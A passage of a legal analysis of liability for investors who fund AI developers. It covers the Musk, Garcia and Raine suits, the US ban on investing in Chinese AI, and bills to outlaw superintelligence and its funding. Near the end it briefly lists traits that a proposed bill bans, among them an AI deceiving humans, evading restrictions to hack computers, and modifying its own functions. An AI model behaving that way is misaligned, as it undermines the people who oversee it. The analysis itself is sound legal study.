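*Cisco* does not affect claims under state law. Many states follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, under which people are liable if they know that someone is breaching a duty and give that person substantial assistance or encouragement. Sotomayor's dissent cites the same work for the further requirement that the assistance be a substantial factor in causing the harm. *Halberstam* involved a claim of this kind, and such claims remain the natural ones to bring when the injury happens in the United States, including one caused by an AI company's product.

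State law is less useful for injuries abroad. Chiquita, an American banana company, paid more than $1.7 million to a Colombian paramilitary group between 1997 and 2004, and families of people the group murdered sued in Florida. Steptoe reports that the judge dismissed their claims under state common law but allowed their claims under Colombian law to continue. In June 2024 a jury awarded $38.3 million over the deaths of eight men.

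The Colombian claim was for carelessly creating a dangerous situation, which is easier to prove than deliberate complicity. But two appeals judges suggested in January 2026 that the jury's instructions had used the wrong American rules to fill gaps in Colombian law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chiquita Paramilitary Verdict Hangs Over Choice-of-Law Clash* (2026). This verdict may therefore be overturned on appeal, as may the one against BNP Paribas.

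If foreign-law claims survive, a foreign AI ban could create a risk for American funders. Suppose Brazil outlawed a type of AI system, and a developer there built one that injured people. The victims might sue the developer's California investors in a US court under Brazilian tort law. The investors would probably argue, as BNP Paribas does, that their conduct was lawful where it took place.

Victims can also sue under any federal statute that expressly covers accessories, as the anti-terrorism law does. The federal human trafficking law goes further in one respect by allowing suits against anyone who knowingly benefits from taking part in a trafficking venture. Investors always hope to benefit, so the difficulty is proving that they took part. The Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against Deutsche Bank over Islamic State's finances because the victims' families had not sufficiently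 alleged participation, according to Law360's *Deutsche Bank Beats 2nd Circ. Case Over IS Banking Claims*.

A ban on financing does not by itself give victims a right to sue. Only the government can enforce the penalties in American sanctions law, and in 2023 a federal appeals court held in a different case against BNP Paribas that the common law provides no private claim for breaking banking sanctions. The Sudanese refugees could use the bank's guilty plea only as evidence. Congress can also let only a regulator sue accomplices, as it did after *Central Bank*, when it allowed the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not the investors who lost money, to sue those who aid a fraud.

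To let injured people sue funders under a law banning some kind of AI development, Congress would have to make that right clear in the statute. If the statute allowed suits against the developer but didn't mention anyone who helped, a venture fund could rely on that omission in its defense, as Cisco's executives did.

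## Investors in AI companies as defendants

Owning part of a company does not normally make someone liable for what the company does. If an AI developer owes its victims $10 billion and has only $4 billion, the victims can take everything the developer owns, but they cannot collect the rest from its shareholders. Each shareholder loses at most the value of their shares. This rule, called limited liability, protects both a founder who owns half of the company and a pension fund that owns a few thousand shares.

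Courts make an exception to limited liability for shareholders who misuse their control. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (M.D. Fla. 2025) sets out Florida's test. The claimant must show that the shareholder dominated the company so completely that it had no independent existence, that the shareholder used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and that this use caused the injury. Owning every share does not prove any of these conditions. A venture fund with 8% of a developer and one seat on its board would rarely meet the first.

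Limited liability does not excuse shareholders from their own wrongs. A fund manager who orders a developer's engineers to skip a safety test may be liable for giving the order, whether or not he owns shares. An investor who aids and abets the company's wrong may also be liable, and can owe far more than the original investment, because limited liability protects shareholders only from the company's debts.

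### Musk's claim against Microsoft

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI as a charity in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued the company and two of its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, for turning it into a profit-making business. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, to be paid into a charitable trust.

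Microsoft provided OpenAI with computing infrastructure as well as money. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's pretrial order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes investments of $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. Under the accompanying agreements, Microsoft was to build supercomputers for training OpenAI's models, act as the company's exclusive cloud supplier and receive licences to sell its technology. The first agreement gave Microsoft one model exclusively for a year and barred OpenAI from making it open source during that time.

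On 15 January 2026 the judge ruled that Musk's aiding claim against Microsoft could go to trial. Under California law, Musk had to prove that Microsoft knew OpenAI's leaders were breaching a duty and gave them substantial assistance or encouragement. Jurors could infer this knowledge from the circumstances, but a vague suspicion on Microsoft's part would not be enough. The judge cited a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, doubted that OpenAI's big donors had funded an open project so that it could become closed and commercial. Notes of an executives' meeting in October 2020 mentioned not wanting "to get caught up in something".

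In its defense, Microsoft pointed out that no witness had described anyone telling the company about a duty to Musk. OpenAI had also assured Microsoft in writing, in each of the three main deals, that the agreements would not breach an obligation to anyone else. The judge left this evidence for the trial, so an investor cannot count on such an assurance to end a case early.

Microsoft also argued that it had not intended to assist a breach. The judge replied that California has no separate intent requirement, because helpers need only intend their own actions. This knowledge standard is easier to meet than the test the Supreme Court applied to the gunmakers in *Smith & Wesson*. But the judge did not have to decide whether investing counts as substantial assistance, because Microsoft did not dispute that point.

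The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine advisory jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted their verdict the same day, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In September 2020, almost four years before he sued, Musk had publicly written that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

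The jurors never reached the question about Microsoft, Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports. The judge also dismissed the claim against Microsoft because it depended on the claim for breach of charitable trust, according to Local News Matters. Neither the jurors nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, or whether Microsoft had knowingly helped them. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (The Decoder, 2026). If that court finds that he sued in time, the claim against Microsoft could return along with the others.

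Microsoft could plausibly say it did not know about a duty that Musk derived largely from emails and conversations. An investor could hardly claim not to know about a published statute banning some kind of AI training, though it could still deny knowing what the developer was training.

### Garcia's claims against Google

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024, at age 14. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked at Google on a chatbot model, LaMDA. According to Garcia, Google refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the founders left to start their own company.

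From May 2023 Google supplied the start-up with cloud services, including the specialised chips that ran its model. In exchange it received a convertible note, a debt that the holder can turn into shares. Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the model behind the app was first built at Google. Google denied creating, designing or managing the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

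In August 2024, the start-up announced a much larger deal, a $2.7 billion agreement that licensed its model to Google. Google rehired the founders and gave up the note. It has since said it holds no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Sewell had died about five months before this deal, so its money cannot have contributed to his death. The support Google allegedly provided early enough to contribute was computing power and technology.

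On 21 May 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let nearly all the claims proceed, including one against Google for aiding and abetting. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true and decides only whether they would be enough to support the claims. Garcia had to allege that Google actually knew of the wrong and gave substantial assistance. The court considered the assistance substantial because she alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and that Google had tailored its services to the start-up's needs. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, Twitter had offered Islamic State only what it offered everyone.

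The weakest part of the ruling is the court's inference of Google's knowledge from internal research into the dangers LaMDA posed to users. Goldman points out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court could not yet consider what either company had done since 2021 to correct the problem. Google may have believed the danger had been dealt with. A company can also know that its own unreleased model is risky without knowing that another company's later product is defective.

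The court also allowed a claim that Google had made a defective component of the app. That claim treats Google as a manufacturer, so Garcia does not have to prove that Google knew of the defect. Such a claim could be more dangerous than one for aiding and abetting to a cloud company that takes shares in a developer. But the court relied on the technology Google had allegedly contributed as well as the chips, so a company that only rented out standard machines would have a better defence.

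Garcia and the companies told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. No jury heard the evidence against Google, and no appeals court reviewed the ruling. Character Technologies had also raised $193 million in 2023, but Garcia did not sue the investors who provided it. Her lawyers told the judge she wished to drop Alphabet, Google's parent company, from the case.

### Unnamed investors in the suits against OpenAI

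Some families have accused OpenAI's investors without yet knowing who they are. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, after long conversations with ChatGPT. In the amended complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents are suing "John Doe Investors 1-10" alongside the company, and say they will substitute real names when they learn them.

Two other suits arose after Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued twenty unnamed employees and investors, as well as Microsoft, according to Fortune (2025). His estate's federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, also lists ten unnamed investors as defendants, according to the estate's law firm, Hagens Berman.

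The Raines allege that investors "directed or pressured" OpenAI to release GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT at issue, sooner, knowing that this would cut safety testing short. They do not claim that funding the model is enough to make an investor liable. The complaint has no separate count of aiding and abetting, so the accusation is closer to personal participation. It does not explain how the investors applied the pressure, and the family would need evidence such as emails or board minutes. The Adams estate similarly alleges that Microsoft approved the 2024 release despite knowing that the tests had been shortened.

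Most of the comparable suits do not name investors as defendants. Papers filed in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) show seven suits whose only defendants are OpenAI companies and Altman. *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), a wrongful death suit from June, also names only OpenAI companies and Altman.

No court is known to have ruled on whether the unnamed investors can be liable. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve cases, including those of the Raines and the Adams estate, and suspended any challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. In April a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons* while the Adams case went ahead. His decision, which did not concern the investors, was based on doubt that the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one (Daily Journal, 2026).

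### Whether money alone has been enough

The two claims against named investors that survived early challenges both involved computing power and technology as well as a financial stake. In *Raine*, the claims against unnamed investors depend on influence. No known suit has advanced against someone who only bought an AI developer's shares or lent it money. But there are very few cases, and plaintiffs have obvious reasons to sue wealthy companies with close ties to the developer.

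No court has said that funding alone can never count as assistance. In *Musk v. Altman*, Gonzalez Rogers treated Microsoft's investment as the possible assistance, without relying on the supercomputers, and the main precedent she applied was a suit against a bank. The Florida court accepted that routine business services are not substantial assistance, which would help a bank that made an ordinary loan. A lender would have much less protection if it knowingly designed a loan around a prohibited training run.

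Of the four hypothetical funders, the cloud company is therefore the most exposed. Holding shares with almost no votes, like Anthropic's Class N shares, would help it deny that it influenced a decision, but it would still have supplied the machines. The pension fund has neither supplied machines nor influenced anyone. The venture fund's exposure depends on what its representative says and learns in board meetings.

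Liability for knowing assistance gives investors a reason to stay out of safety decisions. A fund that presses for more testing is not assisting a rushed release, but the reports it receives could later prove that it knew about the danger. Its lawyers might prefer that it not ask for reports, even though an informed investor may be one of the few outsiders able to make a developer slow down.

### Making every shareholder pay

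Each of these claims requires proof of what a particular investor did. After a catastrophe, victims might win against the developer, find that it could not pay, and have no such proof against anyone else. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), which concerns companies in general rather than AI, Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed making each shareholder pay a proportionate share of any damages the company could not pay. They argued that limited liability encourages companies to take excessive risks with other people's safety, because shareholders keep the gains and escape the largest losses.

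Suppose an AI developer owed $500 billion after an accident and could pay only $300 billion. A pension fund with 0.1% of the shares would owe 0.1% of the $200 billion shortfall, or $200 million. It would owe this even if it had bought its shares from other investors or had known nothing about the danger, facts that protect such funds under most of the rules on assistance.

The main objection is that shares would move to people whom the courts cannot reach. Joseph Grundfest, another American law professor, argued in *The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (1992) that investors would use the capital markets to avoid the rule. Investors abroad, or funds with few other assets, could hold the risky shares, and victims would gain little.

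This objection is persuasive for shares that anyone can buy on an exchange, but weaker for Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have invested in AI developers partly to sell them computing power or to use their technology. These companies have large assets in the United States, and an anonymous offshore fund could not easily take their place. A legislature could spare small savers by applying the rule only to holdings above a certain size, but large investors might then divide their holdings to stay below the limit.

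## The US ban on investing in advanced Chinese AI

American law already bans some financing of frontier AI, whether or not the developer has injured anyone. The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), in force since 2 January 2025, bars Americans from making certain investments in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that develop advanced AI, chips or quantum computers, and requires them to report certain others.

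President Biden ordered the programme in August 2023 on national security grounds. In its published explanation, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), the Treasury argues that along with capital, American investors bring prestige, management advice, contacts and easier access to further finance, all of which could speed up the development of military and surveillance technology. This explains why the rule restricts investors who deal directly with a company more tightly than those who buy its shares on an exchange.

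### Who and what the rule covers

The rule applies to US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States. An American parent company must take all reasonable steps to stop a foreign company it controls from making a prohibited investment. An American director of a Singaporean fund may not approve a prohibited investment on the fund's behalf, but she complies if she stays out of the negotiations, the paperwork and the decision.

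The rule is mainly about ownership. It covers buying shares in a Chinese developer or debt that the holder can convert into shares, as well as joint ventures and some stakes in foreign funds that invest in these sectors. It would also apply to a cloud company that accepted a Chinese developer's shares as payment for computing power. A loan counts only if it gives the lender something like an owner's rights, such as a share of the profits or a seat on the board. An American bank could therefore lend a Chinese developer $500 million at ordinary interest without breaching the rule, even if the money paid for training. Belgium's cluster munitions law, by contrast, treats a general loan to a producer as a crime.

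The ban applies without anyone having to trace an investor's money to AI development within the company. If a Chinese online retailer trains a sufficiently powerful model itself, the ban covers its shares even if AI is only 1% of its business. If a subsidiary trains the model, the ban covers the parent only if the parent gets more than half of its revenue or profit from such companies, or does more than half of its spending through them.

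For AI, the consequences depend on what the system is for and on how much computation went into training it:

| AI system the Chinese company develops | Effect on a US investment |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| Intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance, or designed only for such use | Prohibited |
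| Designed for such use among others | Report to the Treasury |
| Intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or controlling robots | Report to the Treasury |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Report to the Treasury |

An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would pass 10²³ operations in about seven hours and 10²⁵ in about 29 days. An investment that an American would otherwise only have to report is prohibited if the developer is on one of several US government blacklists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List.

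### What an investor must find out

The rule applies only if the investor knows the relevant facts, but knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that those facts are true, or having "reason to know" them. The Treasury considers what the investor could have learned through a reasonable and diligent inquiry. It looks at the questions the investor asked, the written assurances it sought, the public information it checked, and whether it ignored warning signs or deliberately avoided finding out.

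This standard is easier for the government to meet than the knowledge standard in most of the criminal cases, and closer to the "should have known" test in the BNP Paribas trial. It also removes the advantage that Luxembourg's law may give a bank that asks few questions. An investor who learns the relevant facts only after the deal closes must report them within 30 days.

### Exceptions and penalties

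The largest exception is for securities that trade on an exchange or over the counter in any country. Americans may also buy into mutual funds, index funds and exchange-traded funds registered with the US securities regulator, whatever those funds hold. A passive investor in a private fund is exempt if it commits no more than $2 million, or if the fund promises by contract not to use the investor's money for a covered deal. These exceptions do not apply if the investor gets rights in the Chinese company beyond the standard protections for minority shareholders. The Treasury can also exempt a particular deal in the national interest.

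The maximum civil penalty is a fixed sum or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. *Treasury Inflates Fines for Shady Tech Investments in Risky Nations* (2025) gives the 2025 fixed sum as $377,700. Wilful violations are crimes, punishable by fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The same penalties apply to anyone who aids or abets a violation, so an adviser who knowingly helped disguise a forbidden share purchase could be an accomplice to the financing. The Treasury can also force the investor to sell.

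### A $40 million investment

Suppose a private developer in Shanghai offers to sell a Californian venture fund $40 million of new shares. The developer's latest model took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and it states in its pitch documents that the next will take 3 × 10²⁵.

The fund is a US company and would be buying shares in a Chinese one. The existing model is above 10²³, so the fund would at least have to report the deal. The next model is three times over the limit for a prohibition. If the developer has started designing it, the investment is very likely prohibited, because the rule defines "developing" to include design work and prototypes, and "knowledge" to include facts that will very probably come about. Those definitions make it risky for the fund's lawyers to argue that no system above the limit exists yet and that the rule mentions planned activities for joint ventures but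 not for share purchases. The fund could owe $80 million in civil penalties and have to sell the shares.

Now suppose the developer lists in Hong Kong a year later and the fund buys $40 million of its shares on the exchange. Unless separate sanctions name the company, this is allowed and the fund need not tell the Treasury, even if it knows how the developer trained the model. As in the KiwiSaver case, the money goes to other shareholders. But the American exception depends on whether the security trades publicly, not on who sells it. If the listed developer issued more shares of the same kind, the fund could apparently buy those too, and the money would go to the developer.

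### What Congress changed in December 2025

The programme at first rested on the president's emergency powers, so a later president could have ended it. Congress wrote it into statute on 18 December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), part of the annual defence act for fiscal year 2026. Latham & Watkins note that the Act adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the listed technologies, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, and Venezuela under the Maduro government to the listed countries.

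The Act also changes which companies count as Chinese developers. It removes the test based on half of a parent's finances, according to O'Melveny, and adds companies under a covered developer's direction or control, according to Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025). Investors will be able to ask the Treasury for an advisory opinion on a planned deal. Keeler's *2026 NDAA Updates to Outbound Investment Rule* describes a new exception for banks' ancillary services, such as payments and underwriting. This exception is generous, because an underwriter can do more than most shareholders to get money to a company. Seward & Kissel's *Congress Passes Expanded Outbound Investment Controls and Broader Sanctions Authorities* puts the authorised budget at $150 million a year for 2026 and 2027.

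Most of this is not yet in effect. The Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to issue new regulations, and the 2024 rule continues to apply until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The Treasury published a draft on 22 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December.

The draft would drop the computing thresholds. According to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026), it would prohibit investment in a covered company that develops any "super intelligence system". The name is misleading because the draft uses it for AI in general. Wiseman and Tang's *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (2026) describes it as President Trump's favoured term. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* says the definition covers anything that runs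 on a model, including agent software, industrial robots, self-driving cars and drones. The draft would still exempt purchases of listed shares, and it would apply only to investments above $50,000.

### The first penalty

The Treasury announced its first fine under these rules on 7 October 2026. In April 2025 a Chinese fund controlled by Amidi, the American parent of the start-up investor Plug and Play, had put about $92,478 into Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. Amidi did not report the deal and had to pay $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026).

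The deal was lawful, but Amidi's offence was failing to report it. The October draft would probably prohibit the same investment. *美國財政部開首筆對中AI投資罰單 投資人未申報遭罰* (方, 2026) reports that the Treasury found the unreported deal through routine compliance checks and market monitoring, but has not explained how it calculated the fine.

The case shows that the Treasury can detect a small private investment made through a foreign subsidiary, and it led to a penalty, which the cluster munitions bans are not known to have done. But the Treasury has not announced a penalty for a prohibited AI investment, so that part of the rule is untested. Its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months. This suggests many investors are complying, though nobody outside the Treasury can tell how many deals went unreported.

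### Senator Hawley's bill

In January 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a much broader ban in S. 321, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. Starting one year after becoming law, the bill would forbid Americans to lend money to, or knowingly hold an interest in, certain Chinese companies that research AI or make products based on such research. The ban would cover a company if it also helped China's strategy of using civilian technology for military purposes, helped to develop surveillance, or was implicated in human rights abuses.

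The bill has no exception for listed shares. It covers interests held through any chain of ownership, as well as derivatives that copy a company's returns. A pension fund that knowingly held such a company through an index would therefore have to sell its stake, and the American bank in the earlier example could not make its $500 million loan. The ban covers holding as well as buying, so it would also apply to investors who bought their shares before it existed. But the bill does not provide for a list of companies, and an investor might struggle to tell whether a particular company was helping the Chinese military.

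Other parts of the bill rely on accessory liability. They would ban trade in AI technology with China, including chips and cloud services, and punish anyone who aids and abets a violation. A bank that knowingly financed a shipment of chips to China could be an accomplice to the export. The bill would also make it a crime to intentionally conduct AI research in China or to aid and abet it, with fines of up to $100 million for organisations.

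A prosecutor might try to use the research offence against a venture fund that had backed a Chinese developer with no military links. The fund would reply that the bill covers financing in a separate section, which applies only to companies with such links. An investor's lawyer could make a similar argument from Resolution 1540, but it is stronger here because, if aiding research included financing it, the limits in the financing section would be largely pointless.

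The U.S. Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and congress.wiki recorded no further progress as of May 2026. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### Why the ban stops at China

The outbound rule does not make training a powerful model unlawful anywhere. If a developer in Ohio planned a model of 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the same size as the one in Shanghai, the Californian fund could buy $40 million of its shares without asking anyone for permission. The Treasury objects to a rival state gaining the technology, not to the technology itself. The rule therefore creates no principal act for an investor to assist, and it does not support the view that funding frontier AI is complicity in something wrong.

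The ban on investing in Chinese AI was also politically easier to pass than a general ban would be. Few investors lose business, and most American savers are unaffected because they own listed shares. A law such as the proposed US ban on funding superintelligence would restrict some of the country's largest companies and the people who finance them.

Even so, the rule shows that a workable ban on financing AI is possible. It specifies which investors, recipients, kinds of investment and models it covers, so a lawyer can apply it to most deals without deciding what "assist" means. But its exceptions would leave large gaps in a domestic ban. If the same wording applied to American developers, it would cover a venture fund's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's purchase of OpenAI shares, but not ordinary loans for data centres or Anthropic shares bought on the Nasdaq.

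Enforcement would be easier at home in one respect, because an American regulator could demand the records of an American developer or its cloud supplier. The Treasury cannot send inspectors into a Shanghai laboratory to check how much computation a model used, so it depends on what investors ask and what the developer tells them. Companies could still move abroad. The AI start-up Manus moved from China to Singapore, and Rhodium Group reports that the Treasury then struggled to justify reviewing an investment in it by the American firm Benchmark. The October draft would extend the rule to companies whose main business activities are in China, wherever they are headquartered.

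The definition of the forbidden AI is the hardest part of the ban to copy. Rhodium Group explains that the Treasury dropped its thresholds because the technology is changing too fast for a single benchmark to identify the advanced models. The Treasury can prohibit investment in all Chinese AI instead, since it has little interest in protecting that industry. A legislature that wanted to stop only the most dangerous projects at home could not do the same without cutting off funds for most of the American software industry. It would need a test that separates those projects from the rest, and would have to keep revising it.

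## Proposals to outlaw superintelligence and those who fund it

Unlike the Treasury's rule, a bill now before Congress would impose a domestic ban. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on other very powerful systems, and forbid funding systems with certain dangerous abilities. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Like Senator Hawley's bill, it will lapse in early January 2027.

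### What the bill prohibits

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The second test concerns ability alone, so a developer could not defend such a system by showing that it had never tried to do either.

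*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, had described a wider ban, covering systems that merely match human performance across "a broad range" of tasks and systems that could easily be modified to do so. A system that worked as well as an average programmer, accountant and translator, but no better, might have met the earlier definition but not the later one. Neither summary specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best experts, which could change the date when the ban begins to apply by several years.

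The funding ban covers a larger group of systems. The magazine Reason reports that the bill defines a precursor characteristic as any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, and it counts a company's internal use as deployment. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

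A superintelligent system would almost certainly be able to automate AI research, so the ban on funding precursor systems would cover superintelligence too. Because the bill explicitly bans funding, a prosecutor would not have to argue that paying for something is a way of assisting it, as campaigners do about cluster munitions. But the sponsors' summary mentions only developing and deploying, so it doesn't clarify how broadly they meant "fund" to apply.

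### The pause on larger systems

The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The Treasury's present rule on Chinese AI uses the same figure. Stan reports that the pause would take effect immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, companies could build or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that firms would have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

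Because the pause has no fixed end date, a bank that had lent money for a training cluster could not tell whether the machines would be barred from large training runs for six months or six years. Their owner could still use them for smaller models.

If the pause does not mention funding, an investor who paid for a forbidden training run would be liable only as an accomplice. American federal law punishes anyone who aids and abets a federal crime, but after *Smith & Wesson* the prosecutor would have to show that the investor wanted the crime to succeed. The precursor ban would fill this gap only if the model also displayed one of the six traits. But Sanders and Casar propose penalties for anyone who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pause, which might cover a fund that splits one training run among three companies so that each stays below the threshold.

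Funders can estimate computation before they pay, which is a great advantage to them. A developer knows roughly how many operations its next training run will take, so an investor can ask for the figure and write a limit into the contract. By contrast, a trait such as the ability to deceive people may become apparent only after training, when the investor's money has already been spent.

### Recklessness and the penalties

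The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason, which counts this among the bill's faults. In American criminal law, people are usually reckless if they are aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and go ahead anyway.

Suppose a fund manager reads in a developer's safety report that the next model has a 40% chance of being able to run AI research on its own. She buys $50 million of new shares because she expects the price to double. She does not know that the model will have this ability, and may even hope that it won't, so she might avoid conviction under a knowledge standard and would avoid it under a purpose standard. Under the bill, she could be guilty unless a jury thought the risk was justified.

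Recklessness is the state of mind that best fits an investor who cares only about the return. The Swedish court's test in the Lundin case is similar. The Treasury's outbound rule also applies to investors who had reason to know the facts but never thought about them. Unlike the Sanders bill, however, it reserves prison for wilful violations.

The maximum sentence is 20 years. Sanders and Casar say this is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. They also propose a "corporate death penalty" for entities. The phrase normally means forcing a company to dissolve.

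If that penalty applied to funders, a court could in principle dissolve a bank over one loan. A prosecutor would be very reluctant to ask for this when the bank had millions of depositors, so the threat would deter a large bank less than a small venture fund. Dissolving the developer would also hurt shareholders who had broken no law. A pension fund could follow every funding rule and still lose its whole investment in the company, though limited liability means it would lose no more than that.

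### What it means to "fund" a system

As Reason describes it, the bill bans funding a system. Unless a definition elsewhere in the bill extends the ban to the company developing that system, a bank could argue that its general loan to the company paid for something else. Banks could make the same argument under most national laws on cluster munitions.

That argument would do little to help the funders of a specialist developer. If such a company raises $10 billion, spends $8 billion on computing power for its next model, and uses the rest for salaries and offices, its investors could hardly claim that their money paid only for the salaries and offices.

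A general corporate loan to a large technology company is a harder case. A company might borrow $10 billion without committing it to a particular use, and spend 15% of its budget on AI. The bank would not know that any of the loan would pay for a prohibited system. Under the recklessness standard, however, the prosecutor would only have to show that the bank was aware of a substantial risk that some of it would. The bank's position would be weak if the company had told lenders it was borrowing mainly to expand AI training, but strong if the loan refinanced an old debt on a chain of warehouses.

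"Fund" would cover buying new shares in a public offering, but it does not naturally cover buying existing shares from another investor. That makes it less promising for a prosecutor than "invest", and even "invest" did not catch the KiwiSaver funds in New Zealand.

Keeping shares is even further from funding. Senator Hawley's bill would forbid Americans to hold an interest in certain Chinese companies, so an investor's lawyer could cite it to argue that legislators ban holding explicitly when they intend to. The Constitution also forbids Congress to punish a purchase that was lawful when the investor made it.

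Money promised before the ban but paid afterwards would have no such protection. For example, Amazon has conditionally promised $35 billion to OpenAI. If the technological milestone in that deal turned out to require a system with one of the six traits, the payment would count as funding. The contract would be no defence, because courts do not normally enforce a promise to do something that has become a crime.

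Timing is also a problem, because a fund pays for a system months before there is a system to test for the prohibited capabilities. A court would probably ask what the investor knew about the planned system when the money changed hands. It could instead read the ban as covering only money for systems that already exist, but that would exempt most venture capital and make the ban nearly useless. The Treasury avoided this problem by defining "developing" to include design work, and drafters of an AI bill could do the same.

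### The four funders under the bill

On this ordinary reading of the word, the venture fund is the easiest to convict. It gives new money to a company that does little besides train models, and it has studied the company's plans. The risk is also public knowledge, which weakens any claim that the fund did not foresee the trait. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. A fund partner who had read this would struggle to deny being aware that a leading developer's next model might "greatly accelerate" AI research.

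The developer's promises would not help an investor much either. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to stop or pause if their safeguards failed to keep up with their systems, but none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. An investor who relied on such a promise without asking how the company would keep it would look careless at best.

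A bank that finances a data centre has a better argument, because a building full of chips is not an AI system. But the bill forbids both developing and deploying a system with a precursor trait, so the bank could not defend itself by saying that the chips would run such a system rather than train it. That defence might work under a ban on development alone. Much would depend on the tenants. A lender to a centre designed for a single developer's next model is much closer to funding that model than a lender to a centre that rents space to 200 businesses.

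For the cloud company, the main question is whether computing power counts as funding. An American court might adopt the ICJ's narrow reading of "funds" in *Ukraine v. Russia*, though it doesn't have to, and that reading would probably exclude computing power. However, the cloud company receives shares in return, so it has made an investment using computing power instead of money.

Winning that argument might not help the company, because it could still violate the bill's bans on possession and deployment. If the developer stores the finished model on the company's servers, a prosecutor could say that the company possesses it. If the company sells access to the model through its own cloud service, it may also be deploying it. Banks and shareholders rarely store models or sell access to them, and owning shares in a company does not mean possessing its property.

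A pension fund that tracks an index would probably commit no offence, because it buys its shares from other investors. But the fund may also buy new corporate bonds, including those of large companies with AI divisions, and each purchase would raise the same question as a bank's general loan. The fund would need to start asking its bond managers what the borrowers intended to build.

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, which complicates a ban on funding that crosses borders. A Californian fund that wired money to a laboratory in Singapore would have acted in California, so the ban could well apply to the fund even though it would not apply to the laboratory. A fund in Abu Dhabi that paid a developer in San Francisco would have a stronger argument that it acted abroad, but the developer would commit an offence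 by using the money, and American authorities could freeze the fund's assets in the United States.

### Would the bill outlaw today's models?

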